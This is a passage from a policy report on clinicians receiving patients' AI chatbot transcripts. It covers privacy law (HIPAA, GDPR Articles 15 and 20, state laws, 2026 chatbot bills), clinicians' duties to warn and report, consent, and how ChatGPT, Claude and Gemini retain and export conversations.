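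The chatbot company's copy usually has no such protection. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues, 2026), a guide for primary care providers, warns that consumer chatbots fall outside HIPAA, though it notes that OpenAI and Anthropic now offer HIPAA-compliant products for health care. Giving the transcript to a clinic creates a second, better-protected copy but doesn't affect the company's, which remains even if the man later persuades the clinic to destroy its own.

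A therapist might hope to protect the transcript further by filing it with her psychotherapy notes. The US health department, HHS, defines these as a mental health professional's own notes documenting or analysing a conversation in a counselling session, kept separate from the rest of the record. With few exceptions, a provider needs the patient's authorisation to disclose them, even to another clinician for treatment. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, also excludes them from the rule against unreasonably withholding electronic information.

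A chatbot log does not fit the definition, because no professional wrote it and it does not record a counselling session. The therapist's private reflections on a session where she and the patient discussed the log could qualify if she keeps them separate, but her summary of his symptoms, diagnosis or treatment plan could not. HHS also excludes anything kept in the ordinary medical record, so her reflections would lose the extra protection if she copied them there.

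### Duties that begin with reading

A clinician who reads that a patient wants to die has to respond, even if the patient wrote it to a chatbot several weeks ago. But she cannot tell from the message how much danger he is in today. The AWARE framework calls for a standard risk assessment in such cases, separate from its own questions about AI. She needs to ask him whether he is thinking about suicide now, whether he has a plan and whether he has the means to carry it out. Depending on his answers, she may agree a safety plan with him, see him again sooner or arrange admission.

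A patient's threat against another person can create a legal duty for the clinician to warn or protect that person. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim when they conclude, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. A later California statute limits liability for damages to cases where the patient has communicated to the therapist a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. According to HHS, some states require a warning and others only permit one.

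Clinicians must also report suspected child abuse, and the usual threshold is reasonable suspicion, well short of proof. If the man once typed that his sister's husband hits their son, his psychiatrist may have to report it, even though she has never met the family and he was asking the AI about something else. If the passage might be fiction, she can ask him.

She cannot promise to keep such things secret, so she should explain the limits of confidentiality before she reads anything. Many patients will have heard a similar warning when they began therapy but may not realise that it also covers what they typed to a chatbot months earlier.

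### A disclosure on page 400

Suppose the psychiatrist accepts the whole file at the end of an appointment, tells the man she will take a look, and never opens it. The file is about 1,700 pages long, at 500 words a page. On page 400 he tells the chatbot that he has been saving his sleeping tablets and has chosen a date, and he takes the tablets on that date. Reading from the beginning, she would have needed 14 hours to reach that page.

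The standard in US malpractice law is generally what a reasonably careful clinician would have done, so her not knowing does not settle whether she is liable. Few psychiatrists would say reasonable care includes 14 hours of reading. If she had asked him about suicide that day and he had denied any plan, she would have a fairly strong defence. It would be much weaker if she had skipped the question because she expected the file to answer it, or if he had told her the file contained something he could not say aloud.

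Her saying that she would take a look may matter as much as her not reading the page. The man could reasonably have believed that he had told her about the tablets and that she had decided not to act. If she had refused the file, he would at least have known that she was unaware of them.

She could have searched the file in a minute. A search for "tablets" would have led her to page 400, but searches for "suicide" and "kill myself" would have missed his question about whether anyone would mind if he did not wake up. A failed search might have falsely reassured her, and would also make it harder to argue later that she had never taken on the job of reviewing the file.

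If page 400 of a patient's transcript contained a threat to kill his employer, a California court would have to decide whether he had communicated the threat to his clinician by giving her a file she did not open. Lawyers could argue either side. An unread passage about child abuse is less likely to create a duty to report, because reporting laws generally depend on what the clinician knows or suspects. If she read the passage three months later, the duty would start then.

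In practice, the psychiatrist should avoid accepting a file of that size without conditions. She can say which pages she will read and by when, and return or delete the rest. She should ask that same day whether he has thought of harming himself or anyone else, and whether the file contains anything she needs to know before he leaves. A short note of the agreement protects them both. Clinics that accept email already do something similar when they tell patients that nobody monitors the inbox for emergencies. The agreement would not excuse her from following up an obvious warning, but the man would know what he still had to tell her himself.

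### Consent, trust and other people

A patient may agree to hand over a transcript because he fears what will happen if he refuses. This is most likely when the clinician has power over something he needs, such as discharge from a locked ward or a report for a custody hearing. The pressure is milder with intake forms, but new patients tend to fill in whatever a clinic gives them. Cami Winkelspecht, a Delaware psychologist who works mainly with children and adolescents, told Michigan Public that she was considering adding questions about AI use to her form. A request for the chats themselves would be much more intrusive than such questions, and it does not belong on a form.

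A clinician who wants to see a transcript should explain why, ask for as little as possible, and make clear that refusing will not affect the patient's care. If she cannot promise that, as in a court-ordered assessment, she should say so. The patient can withdraw pages she has not yet read, but she cannot forget what she has read or undo its effect on decisions she has already made.

Once he expects his therapist to read his chats, even a willing patient may leave out his worst thoughts or complain less about her. The therapist may also be hurt to discover that he tells the chatbot more than he tells her. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, a policy brief, calls the chatbot an "artificial third" in the therapeutic relationship and encourages clinicians to treat what patients tell it as a clue to their unmet needs. That is sensible, provided the patient chose to share the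 chats.

Therapists have long worked with diaries on these terms. The clinical psychologist Prerna Kohli describes a patient who felt guilty about using a chatbot between sessions and wondered whether to delete it. Kohli asked to see what she had written and found three months of notes on her weeks, more detailed than anything the patient had managed to say in sessions. Kohli saw them as the kind of record she already asks patients to keep. But most people who keep a diary for a therapist know from the start that someone will read it, while most chatbot users don't have such a reader in mind. The unread parts of a log are more like the rest of a social media profile. A patient who shows his therapist one post has not invited her to read the others, and showing her one part of an exported log should not count as permission to read the rest.

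Other people who appear in a patient's chats have not agreed to have their information shared. Wallace describes a hypothetical client who suspects her partner of an affair and pastes his texts into a chatbot for interpretation. If she gives her therapist that transcript, the clinic acquires the partner's private messages and a case against him that the chatbot helped build. Patients have always talked about their families in therapy, but a therapist's note that a client distrusts her partner reveals far less than his exact words. HIPAA gives him no right to see or correct the messages in her record.

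The AWARE framework suggests asking patients whether their chats include identifiable or sensitive information about others. A clinician can ask this before accepting a transcript, and the patient can then remove names and passages that are irrelevant to treatment. When the exact wording matters, they can read the passage together on the patient's phone, and the clinician can record what it meant to the patient without copying it.

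## Whether the law gives patients a right to a copy

If the chatbot company locks the sleepless man out of his account, neither he nor his psychiatrist can read the seven weeks of messages it still holds. In the European Union, he can probably make the company give him a copy of every conversation it still has. His right to a machine-readable copy is narrower, and his right to have the company send that copy directly to the psychiatrist is narrower still. In the United States, his rights depend on which state he lives in, because the federal rules that give patients their medical records rarely apply to consumer chatbots.

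### Access and portability, applied to one chat

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it both give people a right of access to their personal data and a right to data portability. People exercise these rights by asking the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to use the data. For a consumer chatbot, the controller is normally the company that runs it. If the man used an account that his employer pays for, the controller may well be his employer, in which case he would have to send his request to the people he least wants to read his messages.

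Article 15, the right of access, entitles the patient to a copy of his data and to be told why the controller uses them, who has received them and how long it plans to keep them. The first copy is free. The controller has one month to answer and can take two more if the request is complex. The patient does not need a working login, but the controller can ask for proof that the account was his, which may be hard to provide if he registered under an invented name.

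Article 20, the right to data portability, covers less than Article 15 but requires a better format. It applies only to personal data that the patient "has provided" to the controller, and only where the controller processes them by automated means on the basis of his consent or a contract with him. A company that stores chats to offer its service usually relies on a contract. The controller must supply the data in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format" and must not hinder him from passing them on. Under Article 15, a commonly used electronic form is enough, so the company could send a 1,700-page PDF. The Article 20 format would help a lawyer who needs to sort thousands of messages by date, but would make little difference to a psychiatrist who wants ten pages.

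Suppose the man uploads a letter from his bank to ChatGPT at 3 a.m. one day in June and asks what happens if he misses another payment. He then asks whether anyone would mind if he did not wake up. ChatGPT answers both questions. The two rights would probably apply to the record of that conversation as follows.

| Part of the record | Access (Article 15) | Portability (Article 20) |
|---|---|---|
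| His messages and the bank's letter | Yes | Yes |
| The times of his messages | Yes | Yes |
| The custom instructions he wrote | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT's replies | Yes, at least where they concern him | Doubtful |
| Details that ChatGPT derived from his earlier chats | Yes | Probably not |
| An internal flag for possible self-harm, if the company keeps one | Yes | No |
| The company's general instructions to the model | No | No |

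The doubt about the replies comes from the word "provided". In guidelines revised in 2017, the EU's data protection regulators sorted personal data by origin. They count data as provided when people give it knowingly, for instance by filling in a form. They also count observed data, such as a search history or the heart rate that a fitness tracker records, because people supply it by using the service. They exclude inferred data, such as a credit score or an assessment of a user's health, which the controller creates from data it already has.

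The guidelines are more than five years older than ChatGPT and do not settle which category of data a chatbot's replies belong to. A user could argue that the replies are observed data, since they exist only because he used the service and are stored in his history with his own messages. The regulators accept that a telephone customer's call history is portable even though it includes incoming calls. The company could answer that its model generated the replies from what he typed, and that "this sounds like depression" closely resembles the regulators' example of a health assessment. The company's argument seems stronger for any reply that assesses him. A patient who relied on Article 20 alone might therefore receive only his own messages.

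Article 15 fills most of this gap, because it covers personal data from any source, including data that the controller inferred. It covers the AI's replies if they are personal data, which means information relating to an identifiable person. Two judgments of the EU Court of Justice suggest different answers on whether they are. In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant had asked for his exam script, and the Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments on them were his personal data. But in *YS and Others* (2014), which concerned applicants for Dutch residence permits, it held that the legal analysis in an applicant's file was not personal data, although the facts about the applicant in that analysis were.

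If the AI tells the man that he seems to be grieving for his brother, that reply resembles the examiner's comments. A general paragraph on how banks treat missed payments is closer to the legal analysis, and a company could try to leave it out, but it would have trouble separating the two when one reply contains both. His reading about missed payments at three in the morning also reveals something about him, whatever the paragraph contains.

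### What the copy has to contain

The Court of Justice has since made it harder for a controller to send only fragments. In C-487/21, decided in May 2023, an Austrian man had asked the credit agency CRIF for a copy of the documents containing his data, including emails and database extracts, and CRIF sent him a list summarising the data. The Court held that a copy means a "faithful and intelligible reproduction" of all the personal data. The controller must provide extracts, or even whole documents, if the person needs them to exercise his GDPR rights effectively, though it must also consider other people's rights.

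A chatbot company therefore could not satisfy the man's request by telling him that it holds conversations about sleep, debt and low mood. He could also argue that he needs the replies in full, including the general paragraphs, because his own messages cannot be understood without them. But the Court did not create an automatic right to whole documents. The company might respond that a message such as "I have slept four hours" makes sense by itself, and they would then have to argue passage by passage.

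In C-307/22 (October 2023), a German dental patient suspected mistakes in his treatment and asked for his records so that he could make a claim against the dentist. German law allowed the dentist to charge for the copy. The Court held that the first copy must be free, even if the patient wants it for a lawsuit against the controller, and that he does not have to give a reason for the request. It also held that the copy must cover diagnoses, examination results and the treating clinicians' assessments, and must include full documents where the patient needs them to check that the data are accurate and complete.

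The rulings on cost and purpose apply directly to chat records, because they interpret Article 15 itself rather than a special rule about dentists. The man could ask for his transcript to sue his employer or the chatbot company. It is less certain that the ruling on the contents of medical records applies, because the Court relied partly on a passage in the GDPR's preamble about patients' access to data in their medical records, and a chat log is not a medical record. The judgment still helps by analogy, since it entitled the patient to the dentist's assessments as well as to what he had told the dentist.

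EU lawmakers may narrow the ruling in C-307/22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of its Digital Omnibus package, to let data controllers refuse or charge for requests that abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection. That wording would let a chatbot company argue that it can refuse or charge a user who is suing it, an argument the ruling currently excludes.

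Other people's rights can justify removing some material, but they seldom justify refusing to provide anything. The case for removing the man's messages about his sister's divorce is weak because he typed them himself. Protecting trade secrets might also justify removing some technical details.

Neither article lets a patient recover data the company has already deleted. Before deletion, Article 18 lets a person require a controller to keep data that it no longer needs but that the person needs for a legal claim. A patient who expects a dispute should make that request along with the request for a copy, because the company has a month to answer and may delete some of the data in that time.

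### Having the company send it

Article 20 also gives people the right to have their data sent directly from one controller to another "where technically feasible". A clinic decides how to use the patient records it keeps, and a law firm generally does the same with its client files, so both are controllers and qualify as recipients. A psychiatrist who practises alone also qualifies. The man's sister would not qualify if she wanted to read the transcript for purely private reasons, although he could give her his own copy.

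The feasibility condition weakens the right considerably. According to the GDPR's preamble, controllers have no duty to adopt or maintain compatible systems, and the regulators' guidelines do not oblige the recipient to accept the data. A company without a secure connection to the psychiatrist's clinic can give the man the file and leave him to deliver it.

Article 15 gives no right to direct transmission. Article 20 may not cover the AI's replies, so the man cannot be sure that he can require the company to send them directly. He can instead authorise someone to make the access request for him. Lawyers in Europe routinely do this for clients, and a clinician could in principle do it for a patient. The company will want evidence of the authority and may insist on confirming the request with the man first, which is reasonable for such a sensitive record.

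Three other EU laws on moving data barely apply to AI assistants at present. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to provide free, continuous data portability to users and to third parties that users authorise. It covers data generated by the user's activity as well as data the user provided, which would make the assistant's replies easier to claim. But it applies only to services that the European Commission has designated. Virtual assistants are among the categories the Commission can designate, but none was among the 22 services in its first round in September 2023.

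The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives people access to data from connected products such as cars and watches. It covers a virtual assistant only when someone uses it to operate such a product, so it could apply to a request to dim the bedroom lights but not to a conversation about why someone cannot sleep. From 2029, the European Health Data Space will give patients stronger rights over the electronic health records that healthcare providers hold.

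### State law in the United States

The California Consumer Privacy Act comes closest to the GDPR. It lets California residents ask larger businesses for the specific pieces of personal information the businesses have collected about them. A business has 45 days to respond, or 90 with an extension. Personal information includes inferences about the consumer, and California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that businesses must disclose even inferences they generated internally, subject to protection for trade secrets. That makes it difficult to argue that a chatbot's reply assessing the user falls outside the right.

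The Act's format requirement has the same weakness as Article 20. It applies only to information "obtained from the consumer", which clearly includes the man's messages but arguably not the replies. Where technically feasible, the business must provide that information in a structured, machine-readable format that the consumer can have transmitted to another entity without hindrance. "Another entity" is broad enough to include any clinic or law firm. If the company ignores him, he can complain to the state but generally cannot sue, because the Act reserves private lawsuits for data breaches.

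About twenty states now have general privacy laws, and small differences in wording could decide whether a resident gets a copy of the AI's replies. Virginia's portability right covers data the consumer "previously provided" to the company. Connecticut's covers the personal data the company processes, which is much more likely to include the replies. Washington's My Health My Data Act protects health information outside the medical system, including information a company infers, and gives consumers a right to access it. Unlike California's law, it also lets them sue over violations. It may be the most useful law in the country for a Washington patient who wants a psychiatrist to see both sides of a conversation, though it doesn't require companies to provide the data in a portable format.

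The Utah Legislature's *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025), which took effect on July 1, 2026, includes a finding that individuals have a right to "control and move" their data. It requires social media companies to build interfaces through which users can share their data with other services. With the user's permission, third parties can also see what the user posts and be notified of anything new. An amended version that applies from July 2027 gives companies five business days to supply a copy of a user's data and lets users share only part of it.

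The Act doesn't apply to ChatGPT because it covers services that mainly display content from account holders, let them create profiles visible to others, and connect them with one another. A private conversation with a company's model has none of these features. The Act also exempts inferences and derived data that the company generates internally, so extending it to chatbots without other changes would again raise the question of whether replies are covered. Utah residents can still use the state's general privacy law, but its portability right has the same "previously provided" limit as Virginia's.

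The Act is still a useful model for letting patients release only part of a record, which is what a patient needs when the psychiatrist has asked about one week in June. The live connection is a poor model, because a clinic with continuous access would learn of each new message as the patient wrote it, which would bring back all the problems of unread warnings. Utah's lawmakers have been divided about the scheme. A substitute version of the Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026) would have repealed the Act before it took effect, but lawmakers amended the Act instead.

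### Federal health law and the right to redirect a record

HIPAA gives patients a right to a copy of the records used in decisions about them. A provider or insurer must usually comply within 30 days and can charge no more than a reasonable, cost-based fee. But the right applies to providers, insurers and the firms that work for them, and a company offering a chatbot to the public is ordinarily none of these. The man could use HIPAA to get a copy of the pages that his psychiatrist put in his file, but not the thousands that she returned to him. If his hospital had provided the chatbot as part of his care, the conversations might well be part of the hospital's records, and he could then ask for all of them.

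The federal rules against information blocking usually do not cover chatbots, for a similar reason. Congress created the rules in 2016 to stop organisations from unreasonably interfering with the exchange of electronic health information. They apply to healthcare providers, developers of certified health software, and the networks that exchange health information. A consumer chatbot company usually belongs to none of these groups, though it could become subject to the rules by having its software certified. The rules make it easier for the man to bring his hospital records into Health in ChatGPT, but they don't help him take the resulting conversation back to the hospital.

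HIPAA contains a working example of a directed transfer. A patient can use a third-party directive to require a hospital to send records to someone else, whereas an ordinary authorisation only permits the hospital to send them. Congress created the directive in 2009 for electronic health records. The patient's choice has to be "clear, conspicuous, and specific", and the health department's rules require a signed written request that identifies the recipient and where to send the copy.

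In a 2013 rule, the department extended the directive to records in any format, including paper. Its 2016 guidance added that the limit on fees for patients' own copies also applied when the copy went to a third party. This gave lawyers a reason to use the directive, since they could now get a client's file at the patient's price if the client signed. Ciox Health, which handles records requests for hospitals, had been charging such recipients more, and it sued.

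In *Ciox Health v. Azar* (2020), a federal court in Washington, D.C., struck down both extensions. It held that the department could not extend the directive beyond the electronic health records Congress named, and that the department had imposed the fee limit on third-party copies without the required public consultation. Patients can still direct an electronic copy from an electronic health record to a lawyer, but the hospital can charge more for it. The limit still applies when a patient requests his own copy, which he can then give to his lawyer.

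For AI records, the directive shows that the law can require a company to send a file to whomever the patient chooses, without the company judging whether the choice is wise. The signature and the named recipient make it harder for someone else to obtain the file by pretending to act for the patient, although neither shows that the patient signed freely. The litigation suggests that legislators should set the scope and the price themselves. A statute that covered "messages" and left an agency to add replies, attachments and custom instructions would be open to the same kind of lawsuit.

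### Log-access clauses in the 2026 chatbot bills

Several bills introduced in 2026 would give users a right to their conversations, regardless of who provided which part. These bills are a small part of chatbot legislation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) groups the contents of such bills. Its data protection category lists security, limits on training and advertising, and restrictions on sharing or selling data, but does not mention users' access to their own logs.

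Most of the access clauses seem to be based on the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), model legislation written for the advocacy groups Consumer Federation of America, Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Fairplay. The bill would let users access any of their retained chat logs at any time, in a downloadable format that both people and machines can read. The company could not punish users for doing so, for example by charging them more or giving them worse service.

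The most valuable part is the definition of a chat log, which includes what the user enters, what the chatbot generates, and any record of either. It therefore covers uploaded files and the chatbot's replies, regardless of whether the replies count as provided, observed or inferred data. The definition does not clearly include custom instructions or saved memories. Custom instructions could count as input because the user gives them to the chatbot, but details the chatbot derived from earlier chats are harder to fit within the definition.

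| Measure | What users could obtain | Status |
|---|---|---|
| People-First model bill | Their logs at any time, in a format readable by people and machines | A template with no legal force |
| New Jersey A5607 | Their logs at any time, in a portable and readily usable format | In the Assembly Appropriations Committee in mid-November 2026 |
| Federal People-First Chatbot Act | Their logs on request, in a format readable by people and machines | Introduced in July 2026; lapses on January 3, 2027, unless enacted |
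| Vermont H.784 | Their logs in a usable format | Referred to committee on January 27, 2026, with no later action listed |

New Jersey's bill has the clearest path to becoming law. EPIC confirms that the sponsors based it on the model. The bill was introduced on October 5 and cleared its first committee on October 19 by five votes to one, with one abstention (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). It still needs approval from the Appropriations Committee, both chambers and the governor, but the legislative session runs until January 2028. The bill would require companies to keep logs in a portable format and let users download them at any time, according to the official statement reproduced in *Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill* (Pizarro, 2026). Pizarro also reports unresolved questions about the bill's geographic scope, which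 would matter to a patient who lives in New Jersey and sees a psychiatrist in New York.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026) fixes a flaw in the model bill. Winters and colleagues refer to logs that a company "has retained in a portable and readily usable format", so a company might argue that logs stored in other formats are exempt, although the next clause weakens that argument. The federal bill requires any company that retains a log to keep it in such a format. It also adds a right to have logs deleted and lets people injured by a violation sue, but it sets no deadline for providing the copy. MLex's *US House Democrats Foushee, Casar introduce 'People-First Chatbot Act'* (2026) names Democrats Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar as the bill's sponsors. The bill is unlikely to pass in the few weeks left of this Congress, but they could reintroduce it in January.

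BillTrack50's (2026) summary of Vermont's H.784 closely follows the model, including the right to conversation logs in a usable format. The entry lists twenty sponsors and shows no progress beyond the House Committee on Commerce and Economic Development. If the bill does not pass before Vermont's two-year session ends in 2026, it would have to start again.

Two other bills would do less. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have required operators of companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, to comply with the state's general privacy law, including its limited portability right. It passed the House 68 to 1 but did not pass the Senate. FastDemocracy's *S 3817* (2026) tracks a New Jersey bill that would make businesses offer customers a transcript of text-based support chats in limited circumstances. The bill might help a customer in a dispute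 with an airline, but it does not cover conversations with a general assistant.

The access bills also limit how long companies may keep logs, except where the law requires longer. The maximum is ten years in the model, five in the federal bill and two in New Jersey's. These limits protect people who want their records deleted. They could hurt a patient who learns in the third year of an illness that the first months mattered, or whose lawsuit begins late, unless he has already downloaded a copy. The federal bill sets no minimum period. Its duty applies to a company "that retains" a log, so a company that deleted every conversation after a day would have nothing to hand over and would break no rule.

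None of the four measures clearly obliges a company to send a log to a clinician or lawyer, though the model law by Winters and colleagues would allow it. The model would ban the sale of chat logs, but it excludes from the definition of a sale any disclosure that the user affirmatively directs and consents to. A company could therefore send the man's transcript to his psychiatrist at his request, even for a fee, or it could refuse. A legislator who wanted to require such disclosures could borrow the wording of HIPAA's directive and add the user-selected portion from Utah's amended Act, so that a patient could name both the recipient and the weeks to send.

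## What companies keep, delete and export

The sleepless man can show his psychiatrist what he typed in April only if the messages still exist when he asks for them and she can open and read the file. Both depend largely on the company's policies and on settings he may never have looked at.

### How long a conversation lasts

OpenAI keeps ordinary ChatGPT conversations, including archived ones, until the user deletes them. Google deletes Gemini conversations after 18 months unless the user changes the setting, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives no fixed expiry date for Claude chats that the user doesn't delete. The table lists these policies alongside each company's export arrangements, which come from OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, Anthropic's *Export your Claude data* and Google's *Download your Gemini Apps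 data*.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats the user leaves alone | Kept until the user deletes them | No fixed expiry date | Deleted after 18 months by default |
| Chats the user deletes | Erased within 30 days, with exceptions | Erased within 30 days, with exceptions | Removed, except copies that human reviewers have seen |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | No separate period given | 72 hours |
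| Copies that may last longer | De-identified chats; anything needed for security or legal reasons | De-identified training data, up to 5 years; flagged chats, up to 2 years | Human-reviewed chats, up to 3 years |
| Wait for an export | Up to 7 days | "A small delay" | A few hours to a few days |
| Life of the download link | 24 hours | 24 hours, and it may work only once | 7 days |
| Format | A viewer for the browser, plus JSON data files | JSON data files | HTML, or JSON if the user selects it |

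Gemini's default setting could delete messages that a patient needs to win a lawsuit. California generally gives people two years to sue over a personal injury. Someone who wrote to Gemini about an injury in April 2025 and never changed the setting would have lost those messages by the end of October 2026, about six months before the deadline. By then the patient might also have had a legal duty to keep them.

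Temporary chats also distort the record. People have most reason to use them for things they don't want anyone to see, so the record may leave out the patient's worst night. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, users cannot reopen an unsaved temporary chat from their history once they leave it, although OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. A psychiatrist who reads seven weeks of calm conversations about caffeine and screens should ask whether the patient ever used a temporary chat.

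*One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a memory summary ChatGPT derived from a chat may remain for 30 days after the user deletes the chat. ChatGPT could therefore mention the death of a user's brother weeks after he deleted the only chat in which he had brought it up.

Companies also change their policies for existing users. In 2025 Anthropic asked Claude users to decide by October 8 whether it could train its models on their chats, and extended retention to five years for those who agreed (Anthropic, 2025). The change covered only new or resumed chats, so if a user who had agreed added one line to an old conversation, the longer period would apply to that conversation too.

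### Copies the patient cannot get back

The copies that companies keep longest are mostly of no use to the patient. Google separates chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, then keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. Anthropic also de-identifies its five-year training copies. Cutting the link to the account protects the user, but the company then cannot readily find his conversations when he asks for them. His privacy is still at some risk, because the text may contain his sister's name or the details of her divorce.

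If Anthropic's automated systems flag a conversation for violating its usage policy, the company may keep the messages and replies for up to two years, and the scores its safety software gave them for up to seven. Once Anthropic has deleted the messages, an investigator might still be able to learn that the software had flagged the conversation, but could not read it to judge whether the software was right.

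Cross-Border Data Forum's *New Study* summarises a comparison of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The study found that most of the companies behind these chatbots train on consumer chats by default and let some people inside the company read them. They also use the data in ways many users don't know about, even after users delete their messages. The study attributes the problem less to abuse than to how little users can see of these practices.

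### Getting the file

A ChatGPT user requests an export in the settings, and OpenAI sends a link by email or text message when the file is ready. If a man makes the request on Monday for an appointment on Friday, the link may not arrive until the following Monday. He then has 24 hours to download the file. He has to be signed in to the account that made the request, so forwarding the link to his psychiatrist would not work. If he is admitted to hospital that week and hands in his phone, the link may arrive and expire before he sees it, and he would have to request another export and wait again.

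OpenAI users who cannot sign in, for example because they have forgotten their password, can request their data through the company's online privacy portal. They may have to prove ownership through the email address or phone number on the account, which someone who signed up with an old work address might not be able to do.

Exporting data does not restore a chat the user has already deleted, and OpenAI's support staff cannot restore it either. OpenAI advises users to check, before deleting anything, that their export contains the conversations they need.

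Claude's export leaves out the original files users uploaded, so a psychiatrist could read Claude's comments on a blood test but not see the results. Users also cannot run an export from Claude's iPhone or Android apps. When a personal account closes, Anthropic may email its owner a final download link, but the owner cannot repeat that export. Once Anthropic has deleted the account's data, it cannot send the file again.

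Google's export options suit a forgetful patient better. Gemini users can schedule recurring exports to a Dropbox, OneDrive or Box folder. A patient with a long illness could build up an archive this way before Google deleted any conversations at the 18-month limit. The archive would contain every conversation, though, and Google warns users not to share the folder if they want to keep the data private.

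People who use an assistant through work have the least control. Members of ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Healthcare workspaces cannot export their own data and have to ask the workspace owner about access. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, members can export their chats only if an owner has turned the option on, while the organisation's primary owner can export everyone's. A man who wrote about his debts on his employer's account might be unable to export those chats even though his employer could. Anthropic excludes anything deleted before the request from these organisation-wide exports, so deleting the chats first would keep them from the employer, but he would lose them too.

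Moving a personal account into a work account is risky because, after OpenAI removes the old personal workspace, the user may no longer be able to open an earlier export link or request a new export from that workspace.

### One conversation, two branches

A ChatGPT export can contain messages that the user no longer sees on screen, because the file keeps every branch of a conversation, including those the user left by editing a message or asking for another reply. A sample in *OpenAI Won't Give You Your Data (Not Really)*, by software developer Adam Bishop, shows that each message has its own identifier, the identifier of the message before it and a list of the messages that follow it. Most messages have one message listed after them, but those where the conversation branches have more.

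Suppose the man has this exchange at three in the morning, and asks for a new reply after reading message 4.

| Message | Parent | Content | On his screen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | He writes that he cannot sleep and owes two months' rent | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | ChatGPT asks how he is coping | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | He asks whether anyone would mind if he did not wake up | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | ChatGPT gives him a crisis line number and asks if he is safe | No |
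| 5 | 3 | ChatGPT tells him that people would miss him and suggests a breathing exercise | Yes |

Messages 4 and 5 have the same parent, so the conversation forks after message 3. Another field, the current node, marks the last message of the branch on the screen, which here is message 5. To rebuild what the man sees, a program follows the parents back from message 5 through 3, 2 and 1, skipping message 4, and then reverses the order.

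Someone who read only the screen would conclude that ChatGPT had responded to a question about dying by suggesting a breathing exercise. The file shows that ChatGPT first gave him a crisis line number and that he then pressed the button for a different answer, but it does not show why. He may have found the first reply cold, already called the number, or pressed the button by accident.

Different programs can turn this file into different transcripts, even if nobody means to mislead. A program that always follows the first child would include message 4 and drop message 5. One that sorts all the messages by time would print both replies in a row, as if ChatGPT had sent two. If the man had reworded message 3 instead of asking for a new reply, both versions of his question would follow message 2, each with its own answers.

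A psychiatrist can ask the patient whether he changed any messages or asked for new replies that night. A lawyer or investigator should also keep the original data file with any readable copy and note which branch the copy follows. The data file is ordinary text that anyone can edit, so keeping it does not prove that it is genuine.

### Files that are hard to read or move

Bishop wanted to move his 813 ChatGPT conversations, more than two million words in total, to Claude. He calls OpenAI's export "technically compliant, practically useless" because a reader would need programming skills to put the messages in order. He wrote a script that turned all the conversations into plain documents in under 30 seconds.

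His complaint is partly out of date. The export now comes with a viewer that opens in a web browser, has a guide to the files and lets the patient search the conversations without uploading anything. Earlier exports could include a simpler web page of the chat history. A patient can now read his own export without writing code. Sharing it is harder, because the recipient has to unpack a compressed folder, open a web page inside it and then select the folder from that page. A clinic that blocks compressed attachments for security reasons would not receive the folder.

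Gemini's export has had a more serious flaw. *I Tried Exporting My Gemini Chats* (2025), a blogger's examination of one such file, found a single list of questions and answers, with no titles and no sign of which conversation each pair came from. Suppose the man had two chats open one night, one about missed payments and one for a short story he was writing about a character who plans his own death. In an export sorted by time, a line of the story would appear between two sincere questions about money, and a psychiatrist could easily take it for the man's own plan.

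Google may have fixed this since. *Google*, a University of Michigan guide for staff and students, describes the download as an HTML file "containing the chat threads". But Portable AI Memory's *Google / Gemini*, which documents export formats for developers, still describes the JSON version as a single list of activity and warns that companies may change their formats without notice. A patient who wants to hand over a Gemini export should first check that it keeps his conversations separate.

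Having the company send the file directly would avoid some of these difficulties, but companies rarely offer this. The Data Transfer Initiative, a non-profit that builds tools for moving personal data between services, reported in *A turning point for AI portability* (March 2026) that people can download their data from ChatGPT, Claude and other AI services, but that direct transfer "typically remains a work in progress". European law gives people a right to direct transmission only where it is technically feasible, and the organisation doubts that this condition is still a plausible obstacle.

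DTI has an interest in the success of data transfers, but recent products support its view. MacRumors' *Google Launches Gemini Import Tool for Switching From ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Google began letting people bring their memories and chat history from other AI apps into Gemini. Google's *Make the switch* explains that users upload the compressed file from the old service and can then search and continue their old conversations. If Gemini can read a competitor's export, software for clinics could too. The obstacle is probably commercial, since Google gains a customer when someone moves their history to Gemini, but no chatbot company gains one by sending a transcript to a psychiatrist.

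A patient who imports his ChatGPT history into Gemini to get a readable version or a summary gives a second company a full copy. Google stores imported chats with the rest of the user's Gemini activity and may use them to train its models, although the user can later delete everything imported from a given file.

These tools also move too much at once because, as Tech and Social Cohesion's *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (2026) points out, users cannot easily choose what to bring even where imports work. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, built a free program called Selective Memory to show that users could be given this choice. It reads a ChatGPT or Claude export on the user's own computer and flags conversations that may be sensitive, such as those about health, money or location. The user decides which conversations to keep and what to black out,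 then saves a new file.

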